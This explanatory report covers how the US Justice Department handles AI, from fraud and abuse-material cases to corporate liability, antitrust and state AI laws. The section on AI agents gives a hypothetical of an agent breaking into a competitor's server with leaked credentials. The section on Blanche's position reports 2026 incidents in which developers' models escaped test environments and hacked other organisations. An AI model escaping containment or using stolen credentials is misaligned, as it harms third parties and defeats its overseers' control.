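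Neither the Commission nor Congress appears to have adopted a general enhancement for AI. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, a House bill from November 2025, would raise the maximum penalties for fraud committed with AI. Prosecutors can still use the existing enhancements or ask a judge to sentence above the recommended range.

### AI-generated abuse material

The main issue in *United States v. Anderegg*, the leading case on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is whether the law can punish private possession when no real child was involved. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on "virtual" material that was not obscene, partly because nobody had abused a child to make it. Congress responded in 2003 by banning obscene depictions of minors, even if the child does not exist. The First Amendment does not protect the production or distribution of obscenity.

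Prosecutors used the 2003 law to charge Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, in May 2024 with producing, distributing and possessing AI-generated images. They also charged him with sending obscene material to a minor. In February 2025 Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge but let the other three proceed. He relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish people for possessing obscene material in their own homes. DOJ appealed to the Seventh Circuit.

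The Supreme Court made an exception to *Stanley* in 1990 for material showing real children, reasoning that a ban on possession would reduce the market for abuse. That reasoning is weaker when an image shows no real child. The best argument for extending the exception to generated images is that if investigators cannot tell them from photographs, people who possess real abuse material can claim that theirs is synthetic. Under Peterson's ruling, prosecutors can still charge people who make or share obscene images. The ruling also does not legalise sexual images of identifiable children, which a separate law covers.

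Congress wrote a newer law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, with AI in mind. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI forgeries. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. In 2026 an Ohio man became the first person convicted under the Act, after pleading guilty to publishing forgeries and to other offences, including cyberstalking. The Act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but the Federal Trade Commission enforces that part.

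### Fraud with bots and cloned voices

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with reported losses of about $893 million. That was roughly 4% of the nearly $21 billion in losses from all complaints that year. The true share could be higher, since victims may not realise that a voice or message was synthetic. The FBI has warned about criminals who clone the voice of a victim's relative to demand money, and in May 2025 it warned that people were impersonating senior US officials in AI-generated voice messages.

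Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, defrauded streaming platforms rather than individuals. Platforms such as Spotify pay royalties from a shared pool of revenue, based on each song's number of plays. Smith created accounts run by bots to play his own music continuously. According to the indictment, he calculated in 2017 that 1,040 accounts playing about 636 songs a day each would produce 661,440 daily streams. At half a cent per stream, that came to about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year.

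Smith needed a very large catalogue because billions of plays of a few songs would have attracted attention, so he used hundreds of thousands of AI-generated tracks. *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) reports that he eventually used as many as 10,000 bot accounts at a time. Making music with AI and collecting royalties on it is legal. Smith committed wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to obtain money by deception, because he led platforms to believe that people were listening.

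Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy in March 2026 and was sentenced to 18 months in prison on October 6, according to the Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that prosecutors had wanted nearly four years and that Smith agreed to return $8 million. The defence argued that the scheme had hardly affected other musicians, but prosecutors and industry groups disputed this. Because the money came from a shared pool, payments to Smith left less for other artists.

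DOJ put AI in the headline of its announcement, but Judge John Koeltl emphasised the length of the fraud and the millions stolen when he explained the sentence. Another Manhattan judge was more lenient with the Ukrainian developer of OnlyFake, a website that used AI to make false identity documents, and found that the year he had already spent in jail was enough, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but neither suggests that using AI automatically brings a severe sentence.

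In a smaller case, a Florida man used AI to impersonate a popular streamer and sell a fake endorsement to the creators of a memecoin, a type of novelty cryptocurrency. Phillips (2026) reported in November that a judge had sent the man to prison for the scheme, which brought in about $260,000 (*Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer*).

### AI washing

Prosecutors treat AI washing, or falsely claiming to use AI, as ordinary fraud on investors or customers. Albert Saniger founded Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to complete online purchases automatically. According to the Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, he raised more than $40 million, partly by telling investors that AI handled the purchases except in unusual cases.

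Prosecutors allege that the app's real automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed orders by hand. Saniger had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never worked consistently. He allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and told employees to keep the rate secret. The alleged secrecy matters because prosecutors must prove that he meant to deceive investors, since an honest but mistaken forecast about a product would not be fraud.

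Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each carrying up to 20 years in prison. He pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and was released on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* groups the case with older prosecutions of technology companies that claimed their own inventions did work actually done by people or by other firms' equipment. In a similar case, the firm noted, the former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company that exaggerated what its AI fraud detector had done, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day.

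### Russian influence operations

Foreign propaganda is not generally a crime in itself, even when it is false. In 2024, DOJ therefore used sanctions, money laundering and trademark laws against two Russian campaigns.

In July 2024 DOJ seized two internet domains and obtained warrants to search 968 accounts on X, formerly Twitter. An employee of the Russian state broadcaster RT had helped develop software that used AI to create fictitious people, many of them supposedly American, who posted in support of Russian aims. An officer of Russia's security service, the FSB, was also involved. The operators registered the accounts with email addresses created on the two domains. DOJ argued that the FSB's use of US domain services and the payments for them were illegal because the FSB was under American sanctions. X suspended the accounts.

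That September, DOJ seized 32 domains used in a campaign called Doppelganger. Russian companies working under Kremlin direction had copied the websites of news organisations such as *The Washington Post* and Fox News, filled the copies with their own articles, and promoted them through fake profiles and advertisements, some made with AI. DOJ's legal theory in this case combined trademark infringement with money laundering. Seizures can disable a network without an arrest, which is useful when the operators are in Russia, but the operators can register new domains.

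Foreign influence became a lower priority in 2025. On February 5, her first day in office, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. She also limited criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage. The act requires people working for foreign interests to disclose that work. Bondi said the changes would free resources and reduce the risk of politically motivated prosecutions. The laws behind the 2024 seizures remained in force. The DOJ Super Intelligence Task Force has foreign states among its targets, but it is a coordinating body and cannot by itself replace the FBI's specialist investigators.

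### What prosecutors ask companies

A company can commit a federal crime through its employees. Generally, the employee must have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. Prosecutors consider the quality of the company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it as well as the employee.

DOJ's Criminal Division added AI to its handbook for judging corporate compliance programmes in September 2024. Prosecutors were to ask whether a company had assessed the risks of the technology it used, what it had done to reduce them and how far people were involved, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* (2024). The questions covered AI in compliance work as well as in the main business, as Law360's *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program* reported. A bank that used AI to detect money laundering,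 for instance, might have to show that someone checked the results. DOJ has continued to emphasise the handbook under Trump, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Significant Developments to DOJ Enforcement Priorities*.

The nine-page memorandum of December 3, 2026 deals only with AI. It keeps the earlier focus on risk but gives more attention to what AI systems can do on their own. According to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, companies should be ready to explain what they authorise their AI to do, what tools they use to track risks and how managers learn of incidents. In the department's announcement, task force co-chair Stephen Weiss urged companies to limit the authority of AI agents, monitor their effects in real time and accept independent testing.

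A company can earn credit even when its programme fails to prevent a crime. Prosecutors will look favourably on a programme that directs resources to the greatest risks, and on early detection that lets the company fix the problem and report itself. Instructing an AI system to "follow the law" is not enough, but DOJ says it does not require any particular technology, test or record. This gives companies flexibility, but they may not learn whether their controls were adequate until prosecutors examine them after an incident.

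The Criminal Division will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily reports misconduct, cooperates fully and corrects the problem promptly, unless the offence has aggravating features, according to Paul Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*. DOJ reported five such decisions in 2025. Under a newer policy, described by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), cooperation and reform also affect the size of any penalty and whether the company must accept an independent monitor. Besides disclosing the misconduct, the company must identify the individuals responsible.

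### When an AI agent breaks the law

DOJ says in the memorandum that unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself make a company criminally liable. Most serious federal crimes require a guilty state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, and the law does not recognise an AI system as a person who can have one. Prosecutors must therefore show that a human being had it. Some crimes, including certain food and drug offences, require no intent.

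Suppose a construction company uses an AI agent to prepare bids. The agent finds a competitor's password in leaked data, logs in to the competitor's server and copies its prices. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation. If nobody at the company wanted or expected the break-in, prosecutors would struggle to prove intent. If staff also noticed the login quickly, stopped the agent and reported the incident, DOJ would have little reason to bring a case, though the competitor could still sue.

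Now suppose a sales manager sees an alert, realises that the agent is probably breaking in, turns off its activity logs to avoid finding out, and keeps using the prices. This could count as knowledge under the Supreme Court's 2011 test for wilful blindness, which requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Because the manager was doing company work for the company's benefit, the company could be guilty too.

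A manager who never read the alerts might be careless, even seriously so, without being wilfully blind. Jurors may find this distinction hard to apply. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that they may regard unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable and take it as evidence of poor safeguards. Each publicised incident makes it harder for other companies to say later that they had no warning.

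### Blanche's position and its critics

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI system had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. By late September, the FBI had not announced an investigation into any of these incidents.

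Attorney General Todd Blanche says DOJ will investigate anyone in the AI industry who breaks criminal law but has no plans to regulate AI. Asked about new AI laws, he answered, "We don't need it" (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). FBI Director Kash Patel took a narrower view of enforcement in September, telling Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models to commit crimes. He said it would be wrong to punish developers whose lawful products criminals later altered.

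Patel's standard fits criminals who build hacking tools, but it does not address the 2026 break-ins, which the developers' own models carried out during testing. It is also narrower than the standard in the December memorandum, under which wilful blindness can be enough for liability even if nobody built the model to commit a crime.

Jack Nelson, a security and legal executive at the software company Ivanti, compared the problem to keeping a tiger in an unlocked cage when the owner doesn't want it to hurt anyone but knows that it could. Nelson was not sure today's models were that dangerous, but thought responsibility should depend on what developers knew and what safeguards they had. The incidents also led Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to call for slower AI development, and Senator Josh Hawley opened a congressional inquiry.

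Blanche is right that existing law covers deliberate AI crime, as the fraud cases show. But the critics have identified a gap, because criminal law does little about accidents that a developer could have prevented, and prosecutors cannot require a safety test beforehand. Civil suits can fill part of that gap after someone has suffered harm. Closing more of it would require Congress or a regulator to set safety duties in advance, which Blanche opposes.

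### Legal protection for outside testers

Independent researchers can find dangerous faults in an AI system before those faults cause an incident, but testing someone else's system carries legal risks. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law, prohibits bypassing technical controls that restrict access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years on the advice of the Copyright Office.

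In April 2024 DOJ's computer crime section supported an exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which generally prohibits bypassing access controls on copyrighted works. The exemption would have covered good-faith research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI systems. An exemption for security research already existed, but it might not cover this work because a model that discriminates may have no security flaw. The Copyright Office recommended against the new exemption that October, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The office accepted that the research was valuable but found little evidence that section 1201 was preventing it. Researchers' main difficulties came from companies' terms of service and the threat of losing their accounts, which a copyright exemption could not change. Many tests also involve only typing prompts, which may not bypass any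 access control.

Researchers have partial legal protection. The copyright exemption for security research covers good-faith testing for security flaws if the researcher meets conditions such as having lawfully acquired the device or having the system operator's permission. The next set of copyright exemptions is due in October 2027. Under a 2022 policy, DOJ tells prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Companies can still sue, and the policy's definition of security research does not clearly include tests for bias or harmful advice. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow responsible disclosure rules. Without such a promise, a researcher who breaks a company's terms can lose access to the system under study.

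## What does the department do about AI competition, discrimination and state AI laws?

DOJ influences lawful AI businesses mainly through civil suits. The Antitrust Division has continued its work on pricing software and Google under both the Biden and Trump administrations, but civil rights policy has reversed. DOJ used discrimination law against biased algorithms under Biden, and under Trump it has gone to court against a state that tried to prevent such bias.

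### How shared software can raise rents

Suppose landlords A and B each own 100 similar apartments in the same neighbourhood, and each can charge $1,500 or $1,600 a month. If one charges less, it attracts some of the other's tenants.

| Rents | A's apartments let and income | B's apartments let and income |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1,500 | 95; $142,500 | 95; $142,500 |
| A charges $1,500, B charges $1,600 | 100; $150,000 | 86; $137,600 |
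| Both charge $1,600 | 92; $147,200 | 92; $147,200 |

Each landlord earns more by charging $1,500, whatever the other charges. Competition therefore keeps both rents at $1,500, although both landlords would earn more if they both charged $1,600.

Now suppose both landlords give their private lease records to the same software company and usually accept the rents it recommends. The software recommends $1,600 to each. The landlords don't need to talk to each other, because each can expect a rival with the same software to receive similar advice. Each earns an extra $4,700 a month, tenants pay $100 more, and six more apartments are empty.

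A landlord can legally copy a rent that a competitor advertises. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so DOJ has to prove an agreement. When landlords use the same software, DOJ can point to their contracts with the software company.

### The RealPage settlement

DOJ and eight states used that theory to sue RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents, in August 2024. They alleged that competing landlords had agreed to give RealPage confidential rents and lease terms to train and run the software, according to the complaint, as quoted by the news site Common Dreams. RealPage also allegedly designed the software to limit rent reductions and hosted meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information. DOJ and the states further claimed that RealPage used its large pool of data to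 protect a monopoly in this kind of software, according to the law firm Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*.

Under the settlement the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage may no longer use competitors' confidential data to calculate rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that hold rents up, accept a court-appointed monitor and help DOJ in its case against landlords. *RealPage, Greystar, Other Landlords Agree to Settlement in DOJ Antitrust Lawsuit* (Weld) reports that three large landlords have also settled.

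Under the settlement, RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The agreement needs a judge's approval and would then last seven years, though DOJ could agree to end it after four, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

In the example above, the software could no longer use B's current leases to set A's rent. It could still use advertised rents, and if both landlords followed its advice, their rents might rise together. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the antitrust advocacy group American Economic Liberties Project, called the deal a sham because "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". He has a point about the possible effect on tenants, but a ban on using public prices would be hard to defend because every landlord looks at them.

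### Why the Google search case came to cover chatbots

DOJ sued Google in October 2020 for paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default on phones and browsers. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2025) notes that generative AI, which produces text or images on request, was virtually absent from the case then. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. When he heard evidence on remedies in spring 2025, people were asking chatbots many of their questions instead of using a search engine.

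DOJ argued that Google could use the same tactics to dominate AI. A Google executive testified that the company was already paying Samsung to install its Gemini chatbot on phones. Google's search data could also help it build better AI products than its competitors. DOJ asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, stop paying for default placement and share data. It had also proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies, but dropped that idea in March 2025.

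In September 2025 Mehta banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine and Chrome, and extended the ban to Gemini partly because of chatbots. According to a later Department of Justice filing, he also ordered Google to give qualified competitors some search index information and user data, and to supply them with search results and advertisements. He refused to order the sale of Chrome or a complete ban on payments. He reasoned that a payment ban could badly hurt browser and phone companies that depend on Google's money, and that AI companies had become serious competitors.

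Both sides appealed. Google is challenging the monopoly finding and the remedies. The Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on October 21, defends applying the remedies to generative AI and argues that Mehta put other concerns ahead of restoring competition when he rejected the payment ban. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* says the cross-appeal also seeks the sale of Chrome, but the brief's cross-appeal argument concerns only payments. The group expects the appeals court in Washington to hear the case in early 2027.

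### The 2024 statement and two reported inquiries

In July 2024, DOJ, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the European Commission and Britain's competition authority issued a joint statement on generative AI. They warned that a few companies might control essential chips, computing power, data and expertise, and that large companies might use investments or partnerships to absorb potential competitors. The statement created no new rules, and each authority still has to prove a case under its own law.

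Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that DOJ had sent subpoenas to Nvidia in an antitrust inquiry into whether the company penalised customers who also bought from competitors. Nvidia denied receiving a subpoena. The reported inquiry is separate from the chip-smuggling cases.

The other inquiry concerns Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. In August 2024 Google licensed the company's technology and hired its founders, without buying the company. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that DOJ was examining whether Google had structured the deal to avoid a merger review. Google said it owned no part of Character.AI. DOJ has not publicly confirmed either inquiry, and neither is known to have led to a lawsuit.

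### Disparate impact

Suppose a state agency uses AI to screen 100 male and 100 female job applicants. The software marks down people with gaps in their employment and selects 50 men and 30 women, because more of the women took time off to raise children. The screening has a disparate impact, an unequal effect on a protected group, even though nobody intended to exclude women. The women's selection rate is 60% of the men's, below the 80% that federal guidelines use as a rough threshold for concern.

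The disparity alone does not make the agency liable. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the agency can defend the rule by showing that employment gaps matter for the job. The applicants can still win if they identify an equally effective method that produces a smaller disparity and the agency refuses to use it. DOJ can bring such cases against state and local employers, while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles cases against private employers.

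In 2022 DOJ brought its first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. It alleged that Meta's advertising system used characteristics such as race and sex to decide which Facebook users saw housing ads, and claimed both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. Meta settled and paid the act's maximum penalty of $115,054. It also stopped offering a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and built a new ad delivery system. That system compares the people eligible to see an ad with those who see it, then adjusts delivery to narrow differences by sex and estimated race.

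The penalty was trivial for Meta, but the redesign produced results that DOJ could measure. In January 2023 DOJ also supported Black and Hispanic renters suing SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. The renters said its scores relied on credit history but ignored the housing vouchers that would help pay their rent. DOJ argued that the Fair Housing Act can apply to a screening company as well as to a landlord, but it did not judge the scores themselves. SafeRent later settled for about $2.3 million and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders in most cases.

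### The retreat after 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That December, DOJ removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding, such as police departments. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private people could not sue under such rules, so no one else could take over the department's role. In employment and housing, private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, because Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991 and the Supreme Court recognised them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

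The best argument for the earlier policy is that software has no motives to uncover. A developer may not know why a model rejects an applicant, and the applicant cannot inspect the model, so comparing results across groups may provide the only practical evidence of discrimination. Reviewers found the racial disparities in PATTERN, the federal prison risk score, this way.

The argument for the retreat is that unequal results can have causes an employer or lender did not create and cannot fix. A lender's model may reject more applicants from one group because more applicants in that group have low incomes. To avoid a lawsuit, the lender might adjust scores by race, which would itself be intentional discrimination. This is a good objection to a rule that requires equal results, but a weaker one to Title VII, which lets employers justify a disparity. Even under Title VII, though, an employer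 may settle or adopt a quota to avoid the cost of proving its case.

### Executive Order 14365

The administration's objection to disparate impact is also part of its campaign against state AI laws. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy. The order singled out a Colorado law that it said "may even force AI models to produce false results", according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026, to guide DOJ, and to restrict some broadband funding for states that kept them, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence.

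The order also required DOJ to create the AI Litigation Task Force. DOJ set it up in a January 2026 memorandum, which makes challenging such laws its "sole responsibility." The Attorney General or a deputy chairs the task force, and the Associate Attorney General is vice chair. Its members come from the Civil Division and DOJ's leadership offices, and they consult White House advisers about which laws to challenge.

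The order could not cancel any state law. The Constitution ranks federal statutes above state law, but an executive order only directs federal officials unless Congress has given the President power to do more. *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025), published on the technology site Techdirt, criticised news outlets for reporting otherwise. To block a state law, DOJ has to persuade a judge, and the memorandum sets out three kinds of argument it can make.

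The memorandum's first listed ground for challenging state AI laws is interstate commerce. Courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against businesses elsewhere or burden national trade far more than they benefit the state. The administration complains that 50 sets of AI rules are costly, especially for start-ups. But in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of them. After that decision, DOJ must show more than that a state law affects companies across the country.

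Preemption means valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. To argue preemption, DOJ needs a federal statute or an authorised regulation that conflicts with the state law, and there is no general federal AI law. Efforts to pass one that would block state rules had failed as of April 2026, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. A bipartisan draft House bill released in June would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

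Finally, DOJ can argue that a state law is "otherwise unlawful", for instance because it violates free speech or equal protection. These arguments do not require a federal AI statute, and DOJ used one of them in its first case.

### Colorado

Colorado's SB24-205, passed in 2024, covered AI used in important decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and university admissions. Developers and the organisations using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including disparate impact. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. In its complaint, xAI said Colorado was trying to make its chatbot Grok promote the state's views on racial justice.

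DOJ moved to join the suit on April 24. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because companies would have to treat people differently by race or sex to prevent unintended disparities, and because the law exempted systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination (Justice Department, 2026). Harmeet Dhillon, head of the Civil Rights Division, said such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", referring to diversity, equity and inclusion.

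The argument about the exemption is stronger, because the Supreme Court has become very sceptical of racial preferences, even well-meant ones. The argument about disparities is riskier, because if a duty to prevent unintended bias were unconstitutional, parts of Title VII and the Fair Housing Act might be too.

No judge decided either point before Colorado changed course. On the day DOJ intervened, Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, according to the news site Rocky Mountain Voice. A magistrate judge formalised the pause three days later, as Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. It focuses on telling people when AI is involved in a decision and drops both the bias audits and the diversity provision that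 DOJ had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026).

Colorado revised its AI law, as DOJ wanted, but DOJ was not the main cause. The legal site LexBlog points out that Governor Polis had asked legislators to revise the law when he signed it in 2024, and that they had already postponed it once. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also credits xAI's suit and pressure from industry. Polis called the new law "a big step in the right direction", according to MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026). The privacy group EPIC objects that the new law exempts many of the industries likely to use the systems it regulates and does not let individuals sue.

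### Minnesota

Minnesota's "nudification" ban, HF 1606, covers software that undresses people in photographs. Companies are liable if they let users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts that the original picture did not show, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. Legislators passed the law by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricted free speech.

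DOJ filed a statement of interest on August 18, giving its view without joining the case. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, the AI Litigation Task Force's vice chair, signed it. DOJ shared the state's aim and took no position on whether the judge should block the law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. It objected that federal law, including the Take It Down Act, punishes only people who act knowingly and does not cover adults who consent, while Minnesota's law has neither limit. A company could therefore be liable when adults alter pictures of themselves. DOJ also said the state's definition of intimate parts could cover an AI-generated image of "a shirtless man in a swimming pool", according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

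These examples support xAI's claim that the law is too broad, but a state may generally go further than Congress unless federal law or the Constitution prevents it. The case is also awkward for the administration because Executive Order 14365 told officials drafting a national AI law not to override state child safety laws, and Minnesota defends its ban partly as a measure against child abuse images. The state cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

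xAI says it already forbids such images and sues users who evade its controls. Minnesota's lawyer, Janine Kimble, replied that these penalties come only after someone has created an image and a victim has found it. The state also argued that xAI risked only financial loss, which a court could remedy later.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on September 4. He said that xAI had waited almost three months to sue, which suggested no urgent harm, and that the public interest favoured the state. He did not assess whether xAI's free speech claim was likely to succeed, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* on AI Challenge Watch, a site that tracks such suits. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that he called the constitutional issues "complex".

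On October 2 the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) noted. Courts usually consider an appeal's chance of success before granting such an order, but the judges did not say what they thought of xAI's arguments or DOJ's.

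Since Trump's order, DOJ is known to have intervened or filed a statement against only two states' AI laws, Colorado's and Minnesota's. In both cases, xAI had sued first. The order has not stopped states from legislating, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general, including Minnesota's Keith Ellison, urged Congress to regulate AI development itself, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026).
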